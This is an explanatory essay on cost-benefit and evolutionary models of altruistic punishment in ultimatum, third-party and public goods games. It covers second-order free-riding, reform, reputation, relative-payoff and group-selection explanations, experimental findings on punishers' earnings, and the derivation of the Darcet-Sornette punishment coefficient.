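# Cost-benefit models of altruistic punishment: why selfish agents might evolve to punish, and how much

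## What is altruistic punishment, and why is it hard to explain?

Altruistic punishment means giving up some of one's own resources to reduce the payoff of someone who behaved unfairly, with no material gain in that encounter. Economists and biologists study it mainly through laboratory games in which strangers divide real money, usually anonymously and often only once. People punish in these games even when they will never meet the other player again. This is hard to reconcile with traditional economic theory, which assumes that people maximise their own earnings. It is also a problem for evolutionary theory, because natural selection should weed out any individual that sacrifices its own fitness to benefit unrelated strangers. Researchers use cost-benefit models to try to show that punishing, or being disposed to punish, brought individuals a net benefit over evolutionary time. Some of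 these models also give a numerical prediction of how much people should punish.

The ultimatum game gives the simplest example. An experimenter provides 100 monetary units. One player, the proposer, offers 20 of them to a second player, the responder, and would keep the other 80. Both take their shares if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. A responder who rejects gives up 20 units to make the proposer lose 80, and cannot recoup the loss later because the two will not play again. Many responders still reject such offers. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, a review of these experiments, report that responders usually do so because they see low offers as unfair.

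Calling a rejection "altruistic" needs some defence, because it leaves both players worse off. Fehr and Fischbacher call an act altruistic if it costs the actor something and benefits others economically, whatever the actor feels. A rejection benefits the people who deal with the proposer later. In an experiment they ran for their review, proposers who had just been rejected raised their next offer, to a different responder, by 7% of the sum at stake. Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, grant that harm to both sides looks more like spite, but keep the word because the other members of the group gain in relative terms. This defence is weaker, since any quarrel that harms both sides improves the bystanders' relative position. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, instead distinguish punishment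 from spite by its target, with punishment aimed at someone who has broken a norm and spite at a competitor.

### The rules of the three games

In *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment*, Darcet and Sornette (2008) calculated a level of punishment for three games and compared it with laboratory results.

In the ultimatum game, the proposer makes one offer, *m*, out of 100 units, with no bargaining afterwards. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets 100 − *m* and the responder gets *m*. If the responder rejects, both get nothing, so the responder cannot take away only part of the proposer's share.

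In the third-party punishment game, an allocator starts with 100 units, a recipient with none and an observer with 50. The allocator can transfer any amount to the recipient, who has no say. The observer learns the amount and can then spend his own units to punish the allocator, who loses 3 units for each unit he spends. Since the allocator has done nothing to the observer, an observer who punishes cannot be retaliating for harm to himself.

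The public goods game with punishment has two stages. In the first, four people each receive 20 units and simultaneously decide how much to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, regardless of what each gave. In the second stage, the members see one another's contributions, and each may spend up to 10 units on punishing any other member. Again, each unit spent removes 3 from the target, and the punisher does not receive them. If each person gives either everything or nothing, they have the following amounts after the first stage.

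| Members who give 20 | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), heavier punishment cost more per point. Each punishment point a player assigned removed a tenth of the target's first-stage earnings. One point cost 1 unit, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. If the target had earned 30 units, one point removed 3 units per unit spent, while ten points removed only 1 unit per unit spent. Hetzer and Sornette treat the rate in this experiment as roughly 3, which fits light punishment much better than heavy.

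Fehr and Gächter also varied whether the same people met again. Some groups stayed together for ten rounds, others re-formed at random after every round, and in one treatment no two people met twice. A punisher there could not profit from the better behaviour of the person she had punished.

### What a selfish player would do

The standard prediction makes the strong assumptions that every player cares only about their own money, can think the game through, and knows that the same is true of the others. One then reasons backwards from the last decision.

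In the ultimatum game, the responder moves last and, if selfish, accepts any positive offer because it beats nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. In the third-party game, the observer moves last. Any spending on punishment would leave him with less than 50, so he spends nothing, and the allocator keeps all 100. In the public goods game, nobody pays to punish in the second stage, so the first stage is played as if there were no second. A contributor gets back only 0.4 of each unit she puts in, so nobody contributes, and all four players end with 20 units instead of the 32 they would have if everyone contributed everything. Repetition does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody punishes or contributes in round ten, whatever happens in round nine, so nobody does in round nine either, and so on back to the first.

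Each of these arguments assumes that the threat of punishment is empty. If proposers believe responders will reject an offer of 20, even a selfish proposer will offer more. Fehr and Fischbacher note that proposers give much less in the dictator game, where the second player cannot reject the offer, than in the ultimatum game. Much of the fairness of first movers may therefore come from fear of rejection. It is harder to explain why a selfish player who moves last would pay to punish.

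### The quantities in the models

*Punishment efficiency*, written *r*, is the loss that the punished person suffers per unit the punisher spends. It is 3 in the third-party game and in the later public goods experiments. In the ultimatum game, rejecting an offer of *m* costs the responder *m* and the proposer 100 − *m*, so *r* = (100 − *m*)/*m*. This gives 9 at an offer of 10, 4 at an offer of 20, and 1 at an even split. Rejecting a low offer therefore costs the responder little and the proposer a lot. *Damage* is the total loss, *r* times the punisher's spending, so an observer who spends 5 units at an efficiency of 3 does 15 units of damage.

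The *punishment coefficient*, *k*, is the amount a punisher spends per unit of unfairness. In the public goods game, unfairness is the difference in contributions. If one member gives 15 units and another gives 5, the difference is 10, and a punisher with *k* = 0.2 spends 2 units to do 6 units of damage. In the third-party game, unfairness is the difference in payoffs. An allocator who keeps 80 units and gives 20 creates a gap of 60, and an observer with *k* = 0.1 spends 6 units to punish her, doing 18 units of damage. Coefficients from the two games are not directly comparable, because giving one more unit in the third-party game narrows the payoff gap by two, while contributing one more unit in the public goods game narrows the contribution gap by one.

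Darcet and Sornette, and later Hetzer and Sornette, assume that spending on punishment rises linearly with unfairness and is zero when the other person gave at least as much as the punisher. Darcet and Sornette use a line as the simplest approximation to the true curve, whatever its shape. Hetzer and Sornette use one because data from Western subjects lie close to it. Some people also punish generous contributors, which this assumption leaves out.

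The *per-capita return*, *g*/*n*, is what each of *n* group members receives when someone puts one unit into a project that multiplies it by *g*. With *g* = 1.6 and *n* = 4 it is 0.4, so for each unit contributed, the contributor loses 0.6 while the group gains 0.6. A social dilemma requires *g*/*n* below 1, since otherwise selfish people would contribute anyway, and *g* above 1, since otherwise the group would gain nothing from contributions.

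### Why punishers seem bound to disappear

*Second-order free-riding* means benefiting from the cooperation that punishment secures while others spend their own resources on punishing. Sigmund (2007), in *Punish or perish?*, describes the problem this causes as half of a double riddle, in which punishers cannot invade a population of other types, but other types can invade a population of punishers. To illustrate this roughly with the payoffs in the table, suppose that players from a large population are randomly placed in groups of four, and that a punisher always contributes 20 units and spends 2 on punishing each non-contributor in her group.

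Suppose first that a single punisher appears in a population where nobody contributes. She is grouped with three non-contributors, earns 8 from the project and spends 6 on punishing them, which leaves her with 2. The three she punishes still have 22 each, and everyone else in the population has 20. If more successful individuals leave more offspring or are imitated more often, punishers disappear immediately.

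If everyone is a punisher, a lone non-contributor fails too. He takes 44 from the project but loses 18 to three punishers, ending with 26, while punishers in all the other groups have 32. A player who contributes but never punishes does better. She earns the same 32 as the punishers when everyone in her group contributes, and when someone doesn't, she keeps 24 while the punishers in her group keep 22. That advantage of 2 units arises only occasionally, but it is enough for her type to spread. As it spreads, non-contributors meet fewer punishers, and one who faces a single punisher ends with 38, which is more than contributors earn in any group. Not contributing then becomes the better strategy, and both cooperation and punishment collapse.

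Punishing people who fail to punish raises the same problem again, as Sigmund points out, because someone must make a sacrifice to do that too. Perc and colleagues count these second-order free-riders among the main suspected obstacles to the evolution of punishment. Theorists have tried to solve this problem through competition between groups, reputation, voluntary participation and interaction among neighbours, each of which changes who benefits from the punisher's sacrifice.

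### Motive and evolutionary function

A responder who turns down 20 units is more likely to be indignant than calculating. Fehr and Gächter open their paper with the petrol queues of the 1979 oil crisis, in which American drivers came to blows with strangers who pushed in. A driver who hits a queue-jumper acts out of anger and expects no reward. Yet if people can count on his anger, they have a reason not to push in front of him. Fehr and Gächter take up an older suggestion, by Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank, that emotions make threats credible. In biologists' terms, anger would then be the proximate cause of punishment (how the behaviour comes about in the individual), and the effect of that anger on other people's behaviour would be the ultimate cause (why it evolved). The punisher need not know the ultimate cause, just as a thirsty person can drink without knowing about dehydration.

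Motive and function are separate, so a punisher can sincerely sacrifice money even if the disposition to do so was profitable on average. Evidence about motives therefore does not settle the question of function. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, argue that punishers often want to draw level with their target or get ahead, rather than to take revenge or deter, and conclude that punishment also has a competitive function. This may be right, but the wish to draw level could also have spread because it happened to deter cheats.

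Altruistic punishment may have served a function under conditions that no longer hold. *Super-additive cooperation* describes a hypothesis that people never evolved to treat an encounter as a one-off. Ancestral groups were small, and people lost more by behaving badly towards someone they then met again than by behaving well towards someone they did not. Kindness in one-off games would be left over from those conditions, and the same could be said of punishment. Laboratory evidence limits how much this idea can explain. Fehr and Fischbacher had responders play a series of ultimatum games over 10 units. When proposers could see a responder's past rejections, 82% of responders raised the smallest offer they would accept, and the average rose from about 3 units to more than 4. Responders evidently understood when a tough reputation would benefit them, so it remains unexplained why they still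 insisted on about 3 units when it could not.

Darcet and Sornette address the gap between feeling and calculation with an *as-if optimisation*. They calculate how much a self-interested agent would punish after weighing costs and benefits, but state that nobody performs this calculation. They suppose that selection among interacting agents over many generations has left people with genetic or cultural inclinations that match its result. Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, go further by treating fitness (material payoff relative to others) and utility (what the agent prefers) as the same thing, though they acknowledge that the two can differ in general.

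The as-if claim has content only if it predicts a number that could turn out wrong, since one can call almost any behaviour optimal for something. It also assumes something about human psychology. The efficiency of 3 and the return of 0.4 were chosen by the experimenter and don't come from the ancestral past, so a calculation that uses them can match what people do only if evolution left people with a rule that adjusts to the payoffs they face, and not just a fixed amount of anger.

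### Existence and size

A cost-benefit model of punishment has to explain both why punishment exists and why it is as large as it is. Explaining its existence means showing how punishers could become common and then survive second-order free-riders. Any *k* above zero is enough for this. If an allocator gives nothing, an observer who spends 1 unit to do 3 units of damage and an observer who spends 15 to do 45 are both altruistic punishers. Explaining the size means predicting which of these observers to expect, given the rules of the game.

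Most evolutionary models address only whether altruistic punishment can evolve, not how much. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, a typical example, examines how punishment can evolve although punishers earn less than those who do not punish. Hetzer and Sornette complain that most models are designed to capture broad patterns rather than quantities, so comparison with data remains unsatisfactory. Darcet and Sornette take it as well known that punishment can emerge and set out to determine its level.

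That level depends partly on the supposed function of punishment. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* distinguishes punishing to lower a free rider's relative fitness from punishing to make him do his share of the work. In the example with one free rider and three contributors, he ends up with 44 units and they have 24 each. He gained 12 units by not contributing, so damage of slightly more than 12 makes cheating unprofitable, and a punisher can inflict that by spending slightly more than 4. A lone punisher who wants to equalize their payoffs has to spend 10, which leaves both with 14. Deterrence therefore requires much less spending, but this doesn't explain why any one member should pay for it when the other two contributors get the same benefit for nothing.

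## How can punishing repay the punisher, and does it?

A contributor who punishes a free rider can gain overall if her share of the resulting benefit exceeds her loss from punishing, even though others benefit without punishing. Theorists have suggested four sources of such a gain: better treatment from the person she punished, better treatment from onlookers, a better position relative to her competitors, and her group's success against other groups.

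### Better treatment from the person punished

The biologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker made this benefit part of their definition of punishment in 1995. As Raihani and Bshary summarise it, one individual cheats another, the victim accepts a temporary loss in order to make the cheat lose as well, and the cheat then behaves more cooperatively towards the victim, whose payoff rises. Punishing pays in this way if

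chance of reform × gain per later encounter × expected number of later encounters > cost of punishing.

In the four-person public goods game with a per-capita return of 0.4, a member who holds back 10 units saves 6, because he would have got 4 of them back. At an efficiency of 3, a punisher has to spend just over 2 units to make holding back unprofitable. If he then contributes 10 units more in every round, she receives 4 of them each time. If the chance that he reforms is one in four, she can expect 1 unit per later round. She therefore needs more than two later rounds with him to recover what she spent, and recovers nothing if they never meet again.

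Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, replaces the chance of reform with a rule for how the target responds. A free rider starts to contribute once punishment has cost him more than contributing would, and stops again once he has spent as much on contributing as he lost to punishment. Each unit he contributes costs him 1 − *g*/*n*, so damage of *r* brings forth *r*/(1 − *g*/*n*) units of contributions. The punisher receives *g*/*n* from each of these units, so one unit spent on punishment returns

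*r* × (*g*/*n*) / (1 − *g*/*n*).

Punishing leaves the punisher better off when this ratio exceeds 1. In the four-person game it is 3 × 0.4/0.6 = 2. In a group of three whose project doubles contributions, it is 6. Roberts concludes that in many repeated games punishment is not a sacrifice. The condition is equivalent to *g* > *n*/(1 + *r*). At an efficiency of 3, a group of eight needs a project that more than doubles contributions, and a group of twenty needs one that more than quintuples them, because the punisher's share of each contribution shrinks as the group grows.

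This calculation assumes that enough rounds remain for the target to respond and that the target is not already contributing the maximum. Roberts therefore ran simulations with 30,000 agents in groups of three playing 20 rounds. At the start, nobody cooperated or punished. Without punishment, cooperation stayed below 1%, and adding punishment barely changed this when defectors could not respond to it. When defectors followed the response rule, cooperation rose to 94% and about half the agents were punishers. With only one round per group, cooperation reached 12% and punishers made up 2%. Four rounds were enough for cooperation to reach 94% again.

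The share of punishers stops rising at about half because a second punisher is often redundant. If one is enough to reform the defector, each member would rather someone else did the punishing, but would rather punish than have nobody do it. Boyd and Richerson (1992) found a similar mixture in a model where cooperators who punish, cooperators who don't and free riders coexist. Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise that result pessimistically, saying that punishment that benefits the punisher may spread at first but cannot exceed a modest frequency. In the 1992 model, however, every punisher punished every free rider in the group, so more punishment was wasted in larger groups.

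In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues removed this assumption by letting the probability of punishing evolve. Each simulated agent inherited two probabilities, one of cooperating by default and one of punishing any given free rider, and both started near 0.1. Agents remembered who had punished them, and always cooperated when one of those agents was in their group. They reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, with small mutations, for 10,000 generations. In one typical run, groups of five re-formed at random every round, and any two agents met again about 50 times on average. A cooperator gave up 1 unit to give every member, itself included, 0.8. A punisher gave up 1 unit to take only 0.9 from a free rider, so punishers could not gain an advantage simply by hurting free riders more than themselves.

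The probability of punishing rose to about 0.2. At that rate, a free rider who faces four others has a 59% chance of being punished by at least one of them. This was enough to raise default cooperation to about 90%. In a control run, agents could not remember who had punished them, so punishment could not change anyone's behaviour. The probability of punishing then fell to practically zero and default cooperation to 2–3%, so the benefit of punishing must have come from reform.

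The probability of punishing may have stopped climbing because punishment adds little once most agents cooperate. The punisher gives up 1 unit to punish a free rider, who, if he reforms, gives the punisher 0.8 units per encounter, or 40 units over 50 encounters. But an agent who cooperates 90% of the time by default would have provided most of the 40 units anyway, so only about 4 are due to the punishment, and fewer if someone else in the group has already punished him. In groups of twenty with the same benefit, agents punished only about 10% of free riders, yet cooperation reached 90% or more. Averaged over all settings, the probability of punishing was 0.08 with memory and 0.01 without.

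The simulation makes reform very easy. A single punishment secures cooperation whenever the punisher is present, and nobody retaliates. An agent who cooperates also loses only 0.2 units after her own share of the benefit, compared with 0.6 per unit in the four-person game above. Some animals respond to punishment roughly as the model requires. Male cleaner fish chase females who cheat a shared client. According to Roberts, the females then cooperate more, which makes the male less likely to lose the client.

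The evidence on people is weaker. They often contribute more after being punished, but Raihani and Bshary point out that many analyses do not separate the effect of punishment from that of seeing other members contribute. In two-player experiments that account for the partner's cooperation, punishment had no additional effect on whether defectors reformed. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, had some participants rate their disapproval of others in private, so the targets never learned of it. Targets who attracted more disapproval still changed their contributions more in the next round, and this link was stronger than in groups where the ratings were public, so some apparent reform would evidently have happened anyway.

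Punishment may also raise contributions without making free riders contribute. Raihani and Bshary describe an experiment in which the threat of punishment increased the number of free riders, but total contributions still rose because conditional cooperators, who are willing to contribute if others do, gave more. A punisher could profit from this too, since she receives 0.4 of each extra unit, whoever contributes it.

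### Better treatment from onlookers

A punisher who never meets her target again can still benefit if other people hear what she did. She gains overall if the number of her later partners, times the chance that each hears of it, times the extra that each one who hears gives her, exceeds what she gave up to punish. Suppose an observer in the third-party game spends 5 units on punishment, half of her later partners hear about it, and each of those gives her 2 extra units. She then needs more than five later partners to come out ahead. Such a gain is most plausible in small, tightly connected populations, where news travels and people keep meeting.

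Onlookers might treat a punisher better out of fear or out of trust. Raihani and Bshary report that a two-player helping game provides good evidence for fear. Players spent more on punishing unhelpful partners when future partners would learn of it, and they were more likely to help a partner known for punishing. The evidence for trust is mixed. In most published studies, people dislike punishers and approve of them only when they can rule out a competitive or selfish motive. In one experiment where groups could evict members, participants paid to hide the fact that they had punished.

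Paying people to punish may therefore backfire. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) describes a 12-round game with 668 participants, in which some players decided how to divide money and others could take money away from them. The first four rounds had no punishers. The dividers then played four rounds with punishers who received a bonus for punishing and four with punishers who did not, in either order. The bonus undermined cooperation, and the effect persisted after dividers had experienced the punishment. If they had cared only about the expected fine, a bonus that led to more punishment of selfishness should have made them more generous. This is a problem for an explanation based on trust, because the punisher's reward then depends on onlookers not seeing that she profits.

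Raihani and Bshary cite an experiment in which participants punished more on behalf of others when they were observed, even though the game was played only once and a reputation for toughness could not benefit them in it. Concern for reputation may therefore be a habit that people bring into the laboratory from outside.

### A better position relative to competitors

In evolution, what counts is how an individual does compared with its competitors. A punisher may therefore gain by losing less than they do, even if her own payoff falls and nobody reforms. Suppose that she competes with the other *n* − 1 members of her group. Relative payoff is her own payoff minus their average. If she spends 1 unit, her own payoff falls by 1. The target loses *r*, so the average of the others falls by *r*/(*n* − 1). Her relative payoff changes by

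−1 + *r*/(*n* − 1),

which is positive only if *r* is greater than *n* − 1. In the usual four-person game with an efficiency of 3, it is exactly zero, so punishment neither helps nor harms her position. In a group of three she gains half a unit for each unit spent, and in a group of five she loses a quarter. A responder in the ultimatum game has a single competitor, so any rejection with an efficiency above 1 improves her relative position. This covers every offer below an even split.

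The same arithmetic shows that second-order free riders remain a problem. When one member of a four-person group spends 1 unit to take 3 from another, her payoff and the average for the other three members both fall by 1, so she gains nothing in relative terms. Each of the two bystanders loses nothing, while the average for the other three members falls by 4/3, so each bystander gains 4/3 in relative terms. Punishing therefore improves the punisher's position relative to the target but worsens it relative to the bystanders.

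The efficiency a punisher needs also depends on how many people she competes with. If a thousand people compete for the same resources, it must exceed 999. When groups form briefly within a large population, punishing brings almost no relative gain, so Raihani and Bshary expect competitive punishment mainly where competition is local.

There is plenty of evidence that people care about relative payoffs when they punish. Raihani and Bshary describe a two-player game, devised by Raihani and McAuliffe, in which one player could steal from the other. The victim always lost the same amount, but depending on the version, the theft left the thief still poorer than the victim, equally rich, or richer. Punishment depended mostly on whether the thief ended up richer. Several studies also find that people hardly ever punish cooperators when each unit spent removes only one unit from the target, so that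 punishing cannot change the difference between the two. In one prisoner's dilemma experiment, defectors stopped punishing when it could not change the difference in payoffs, but cooperators continued, so at least some people must have another reason to punish.

Relative payoff does not by itself explain why people mostly punish free riders. At a fixed efficiency, a punisher gains as much by taking 3 units from a generous member as by taking them from a free rider. Paál and Bereczkei (2015), in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, found a similar pattern in a strongly competitive public goods game with 80 participants. People punished to improve their rank, the amount members contributed had no significant effect on how much they were punished, and contributions fell steadily.

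The design of some experiments makes free riders the better target. In Fehr and Gächter's early version, for example, punishment removes a share of the target's earnings. With three contributors and one free rider, the first point costs the punisher 1 unit and takes 4.4 units from the free rider, who has 44, but only 2.4 from a contributor, who has 24. Relative to the average of the other three players, a punisher gains about 0.5 units by punishing the free rider and loses 0.2 by punishing a fellow contributor. A player who cared only about relative earnings would therefore punish the free rider and spare the contributors, and so would appear to be defending fairness.

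### Success against other groups

Punishers can do worse than the non-punishers in their group and still do better than the population average. Suppose a group of four has two punishers and two contributors who never punish. The threat of punishment keeps everyone contributing, and each punisher gives up 2 units to maintain it, so the punishers end with 30 units each and the others with 32. A second group has no punishers, so nobody contributes and all four members keep 20. Across both groups, punishers average 30 units and non-punishers average 24. If each group instead had one punisher, and one were enough to keep everyone contributing, punishers would end with 30 units and everyone else with 32. The benefit therefore depends on punishers being concentrated in some groups, and migration tends to spread them out.

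Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, propose that many people are predisposed to punish those who break norms that benefit the group, even when punishing lowers their own fitness relative to other members. Competition between groups could preserve this predisposition, but only if the benefits of punishment to the group exceed its costs. It is harder to explain how punishment first becomes common than how it persists. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) in which a lone punisher loses but punishers who coordinate can gain. Roberts objects that people who can all agree to punish could just as well agree to cooperate. However, an agreement to cooperate would still need enforcement.

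Punishers can also be concentrated without living in separate groups. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2025) places players on a square grid, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with eight neighbours and tends to copy neighbours who earn more. Under direct punishment, players fine defectors among these eight. Under indirect punishment, they fine only defectors among the sixteen players one step further out, who cannot have harmed them but may have harmed their neighbours.

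When the temptation to defect was high, cooperation died out without punishment. With a fine of 0.2, on a scale where mutual cooperation gives each player 1, indirect punishment produced full cooperation if each act cost less than 0.02, and did better than direct punishment up to a cost of about 0.04. Indirect punishment failed to support cooperation at costs above 0.1, and direct punishment failed above 0.15. Indirect punishment therefore had to do at least twice as much damage as it cost to support cooperation, and more than about five times as much to do better than direct punishment. At a cost of 0.03, indirect punishment supported cooperation with a fine of 0.1, but as the fine rose, cooperators who did not punish displaced those who did, and cooperation returned only with fines above 0.58.

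Players on the grid change strategy only by copying more successful players, not out of fear of fines. An indirect punisher never fines the neighbours she competes with, so each fine she imposes lowers her payoff relative to theirs. She benefits when other punishers fine the defectors next to her. Indirect punishment therefore benefits the punisher only inside clusters of punishers. The two-group example has the same requirement.

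### What punishers earn in experiments

Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, tested whether punishment pays when the same two people keep meeting. They had 104 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 75% chance of another round after each one, or three more rounds on average. In every round a player could cooperate, by paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 (or 3 in another version), or defect, by taking 1 unit from the partner. In some sessions they could instead punish, by paying 1 unit to make the partner lose 4. This option raised cooperation from 21% of decisions to 52% when cooperating gave the partner 2 units, and from 43% to 60% when it gave 3. Average earnings did not change significantly. Players who punished more earned less, and in the 2-unit version none of the five highest earners ever punished.

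Punishers might have earned less only because they happened to meet more defectors, so Dreber and colleagues looked at how people responded when a partner defected. High earners usually defected in return, while low earners were more likely to punish. Punishing cost 2 units more than defecting, since the player paid 1 unit instead of taking 1. In the version with the smaller benefit, a partner's switch from defecting to cooperating was worth 3 units a round to the player, or 9 over the three expected rounds. To repay the extra 2 units, punishment would have had to reform partners about 22 percentage points more often than defecting did. It usually did not restore cooperation, and it sometimes provoked punishment in return.

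Roberts objects that two players don't need costly punishment, because either can retaliate by withholding cooperation. In a larger group, withholding cooperation hurts everyone, and punishment is useful because it can target the free rider. This is a good reason not to extend the result for pairs to groups, but it doesn't refute that result.

*Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes an experiment by Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) in which 207 people played in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds and knew which. Each player received 20 tokens a round, each token contributed returned 0.5 tokens to every group member, and each token spent on punishment removed three from the person punished. In the 10-round game, the option to punish raised contributions by 3.6 tokens but lowered earnings by 4.7 per round. In the 50-round game, it raised contributions by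 9.6 and earnings by about 3.

Roberts's figures for the long game show that higher contributions added more to earnings than punishment destroyed. Average contributions rose from 7.2 to 16.8 tokens. If all members contribute equally, each extra token brings each of them a net half token, so the rise added 4.8 tokens to average earnings. Members spent an average of 0.46 tokens on punishment, and every token spent destroyed four in all, which reduced average earnings by about 1.8. In the short game, contributions added only 1.8 tokens to earnings, so punishment must have destroyed about 6.5 per person, more than three times as much as in the long game. Even in their first ten rounds, players in the long game contributed more and punished more lightly than players who knew they had only ten, so they did not simply learn to do this over time.

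Roberts infers from these gains that punishing is in an individual's own interest, at least at the average level. The comparison does not show this, because it is between groups that could punish and groups that could not, whereas a selfish member has to choose between punishing and leaving the other two to punish. According to the magazine Reason, Gächter and his colleagues instead see the gains as support for group selection models, which require punishment to raise a group's average payoff as well as its cooperation. The design also does not exclude a competitive motive, because at an efficiency of 3 in groups of three, punishing improves the punisher's relative position.

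Later experiments have found smaller gains. Sparks and colleagues had groups of four play 40 rounds at a per-capita return of 0.4, without telling them how long the game would last. In the first seven rounds, groups that could punish earned about 14 units less per round in total than groups that could not. In the last seven, they earned about 6 more, but the uncertainty ranged from 12 less to 24 more. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* reports an experiment in which 420 participants could cooperate to benefit later generations. Punishment enabled groups to sustain more generations, but its costs cancelled the gain in earnings.

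Retaliation makes punishing less profitable. Engelmann and Nikiforakis point out that participants in the 50-round experiment could use only a restricted set of punishment strategies. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* summarises an earlier ten-round experiment by the same two researchers, in which players could retaliate repeatedly. When players kept the same identification numbers across rounds, so that feuds could continue, they became much less willing to punish. Cooperation declined and earnings fell below those in a treatment without retaliation. Outside the laboratory people can usually find out who punished them, so the condition for profitable punishment should include the expected cost of retaliation.

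### Do minds shaped by repeated encounters misfire?

In a one-off, anonymous game, the target cannot treat the punisher better later, onlookers do not know who the punisher is, and the group breaks up afterwards. The punisher can then benefit only through the relative gain, which is zero in the four-person game with an efficiency of 3. The usual explanation, as in the hypothesis of super-additive cooperation, is that the disposition to punish is left over from a world of repeated encounters. Roberts attributes it to feelings that make punishing rewarding because it benefited punishers on average, and that persist in an artificial game.

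Such a rule could have been profitable. If 95% of encounters that look like one-offs really are, and the other 5% lead to 50 more rounds, the expected number of later rounds is 2.5. In the example from the four-person game, a punisher spends just over 2 units and can expect 1 unit back per later round. Someone who always punishes therefore gains slightly on average, although she loses money at least 19 times out of 20.

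People's behavior at the end of a game is harder to reconcile with this. Raihani and Bshary cite several studies in which people punished more in the last round than in earlier ones. People who could not take in that an encounter had no future would punish as much as before, and people who could, and who punished to deter, would punish less. Fear of retaliation might hold people back until the last round, after which nobody can strike back, but that would mean they take careful account of the future. People also punish when the target will never find out. Anger could explain that, but a mistaken belief that the punishment will teach the target a lesson cannot.

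The models that support the misfiring argument also pose a problem for it. In Roberts's simulation, only 2% of agents punished when groups met once. Krasnow and colleagues found that punishment evolved to much lower levels when agents expected few repeat encounters, and suggest that selection could favour a psychology that adjusts to how many are expected. People with such a psychology should punish little when an experimenter promises that they won't meet again. The argument therefore holds only if people adjust no more than roughly, or if such promises were never reliable in the past.

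Raihani and Bshary report that people are more willing to punish someone who wronged a third party when they believe that he would also wrong them. We would expect this if anger had evolved to protect the punisher from future mistreatment. But Raihani and Bshary also note that in everyday life people often avoid wrongdoers or refuse to help them instead of punishing them. Laboratory experiments offer few alternatives to punishment, so they may exaggerate how readily people punish.

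The version of the argument in which people mistake the game for a repeated one looks weak. The version in which unfairness triggers anger that benefited punishers on average is more plausible, but it does not predict how much people should punish. In the calculation above, always punishing makes money if 5% of apparently one-off games continue, and loses money if only 2.5% do. Nobody knows the true percentage for ancestral groups. The relative-payoff condition requires only *r* and *n*, which the experimenter sets, although it too depends on whom the punisher competes with.

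## How is the punishment coefficient calculated?

Darcet and Sornette use the same method for each game. They assume that spending on punishment is proportional to unfairness, with *k* as the unknown slope. They then work out what a person who risks punishment can expect to earn, and find the *k* at which being slightly more generous doesn't change those earnings. They solve for the punishment, assuming that evolution has brought it into balance with the person's decision, whereas economists usually take the punishment as given and solve for the best decision. In the ultimatum game, where *r* varies with the offer, the method yields rejection rates.

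### The linear rule

In the general form of the rule, a punisher compares the target's contribution and earnings with those of every other player. The punisher spends more the further the target's contribution is below each player's, and the further the target's earnings are above each player's. Each comparison has its own coefficient. A contribution comparison counts as zero if the target did not contribute less, and an earnings comparison counts as zero if the target did not earn more.

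Darcet and Sornette keep only some of these comparisons in each game. In the third-party game, the observer compares the allocator's payoff with the recipient's. In the public goods game, everyone receives the same return from the project, so only contributions matter. Each member compares the target's contribution with her own. They defend this choice with evidence that people see social interactions from their own perspective, but they do not apply that reasoning to the observer, who compares two other people.

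A straight line is the first-order Taylor approximation to any smooth curve, but it is reliable only over a short range. Unfairness in these games ranges from an even split to an allocator who keeps everything, so only data can show whether people's punishment is linear in unfairness.

### The third-party game

Suppose the allocator transfers *m* units, where *m* is at most 50. She has 100 − *m* and the recipient has *m*, so the gap is 100 − 2*m*. The observer spends *k*(100 − 2*m*), and the allocator loses *r* times that amount. She can therefore expect to end with

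100 − *m* − *rk*(100 − 2*m*).

If she transfers one more unit, she has one unit less, but the gap narrows by two. The observer then spends 2*k* less, which saves her 2*kr*. Her earnings change by

−1 + 2*kr*.

If *k* is below 1/(2*r*), this is negative, and she does best to transfer nothing. If *k* is above 1/(2*r*), she does best to transfer 50. She has no reason to transfer more, because there is no further punishment to avoid. Darcet and Sornette suppose that evolution selected the cheapest punishment that still secures an even split, which lies at the boundary:

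*k* = 1/(2*r*).

At an efficiency of 3, *k* is 1/6, so an observer should spend 16.7 units if the allocator gives nothing and 10 if she gives 20. An allocator who gives nothing keeps 100 units and loses 50 to punishment, while one who gives 20 keeps 80 and loses 30. Both end with 50. The same holds for any other transfer up to 50, because the damage equals the amount by which the transfer falls short of 50, which is what the allocator gained by not sharing equally.

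When *k* is exactly 1/6, the allocator ends with 50 whatever she does, so she has no reason to be fair. *k* must be slightly higher to deter her from being unfair, so Darcet and Sornette treat 1/6 as a limit that *k* approaches from above.

The assumption of a straight line is unnecessary in this game. The observer must do at least 50 − *m* units of damage at every transfer *m* below 50, or the allocator would end up with more by transferring *m* than by transferring 50. The least the observer can spend to do this is (50 − *m*)/*r*, which is a straight line. He would spend the same amount if he compared the allocator with himself instead of with the recipient. He has 50 units, so the gap between him and the allocator is 50 − *m*, half the gap between allocator and recipient, and the coefficient would be 1/3 instead of 1/6.

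### What observers spent

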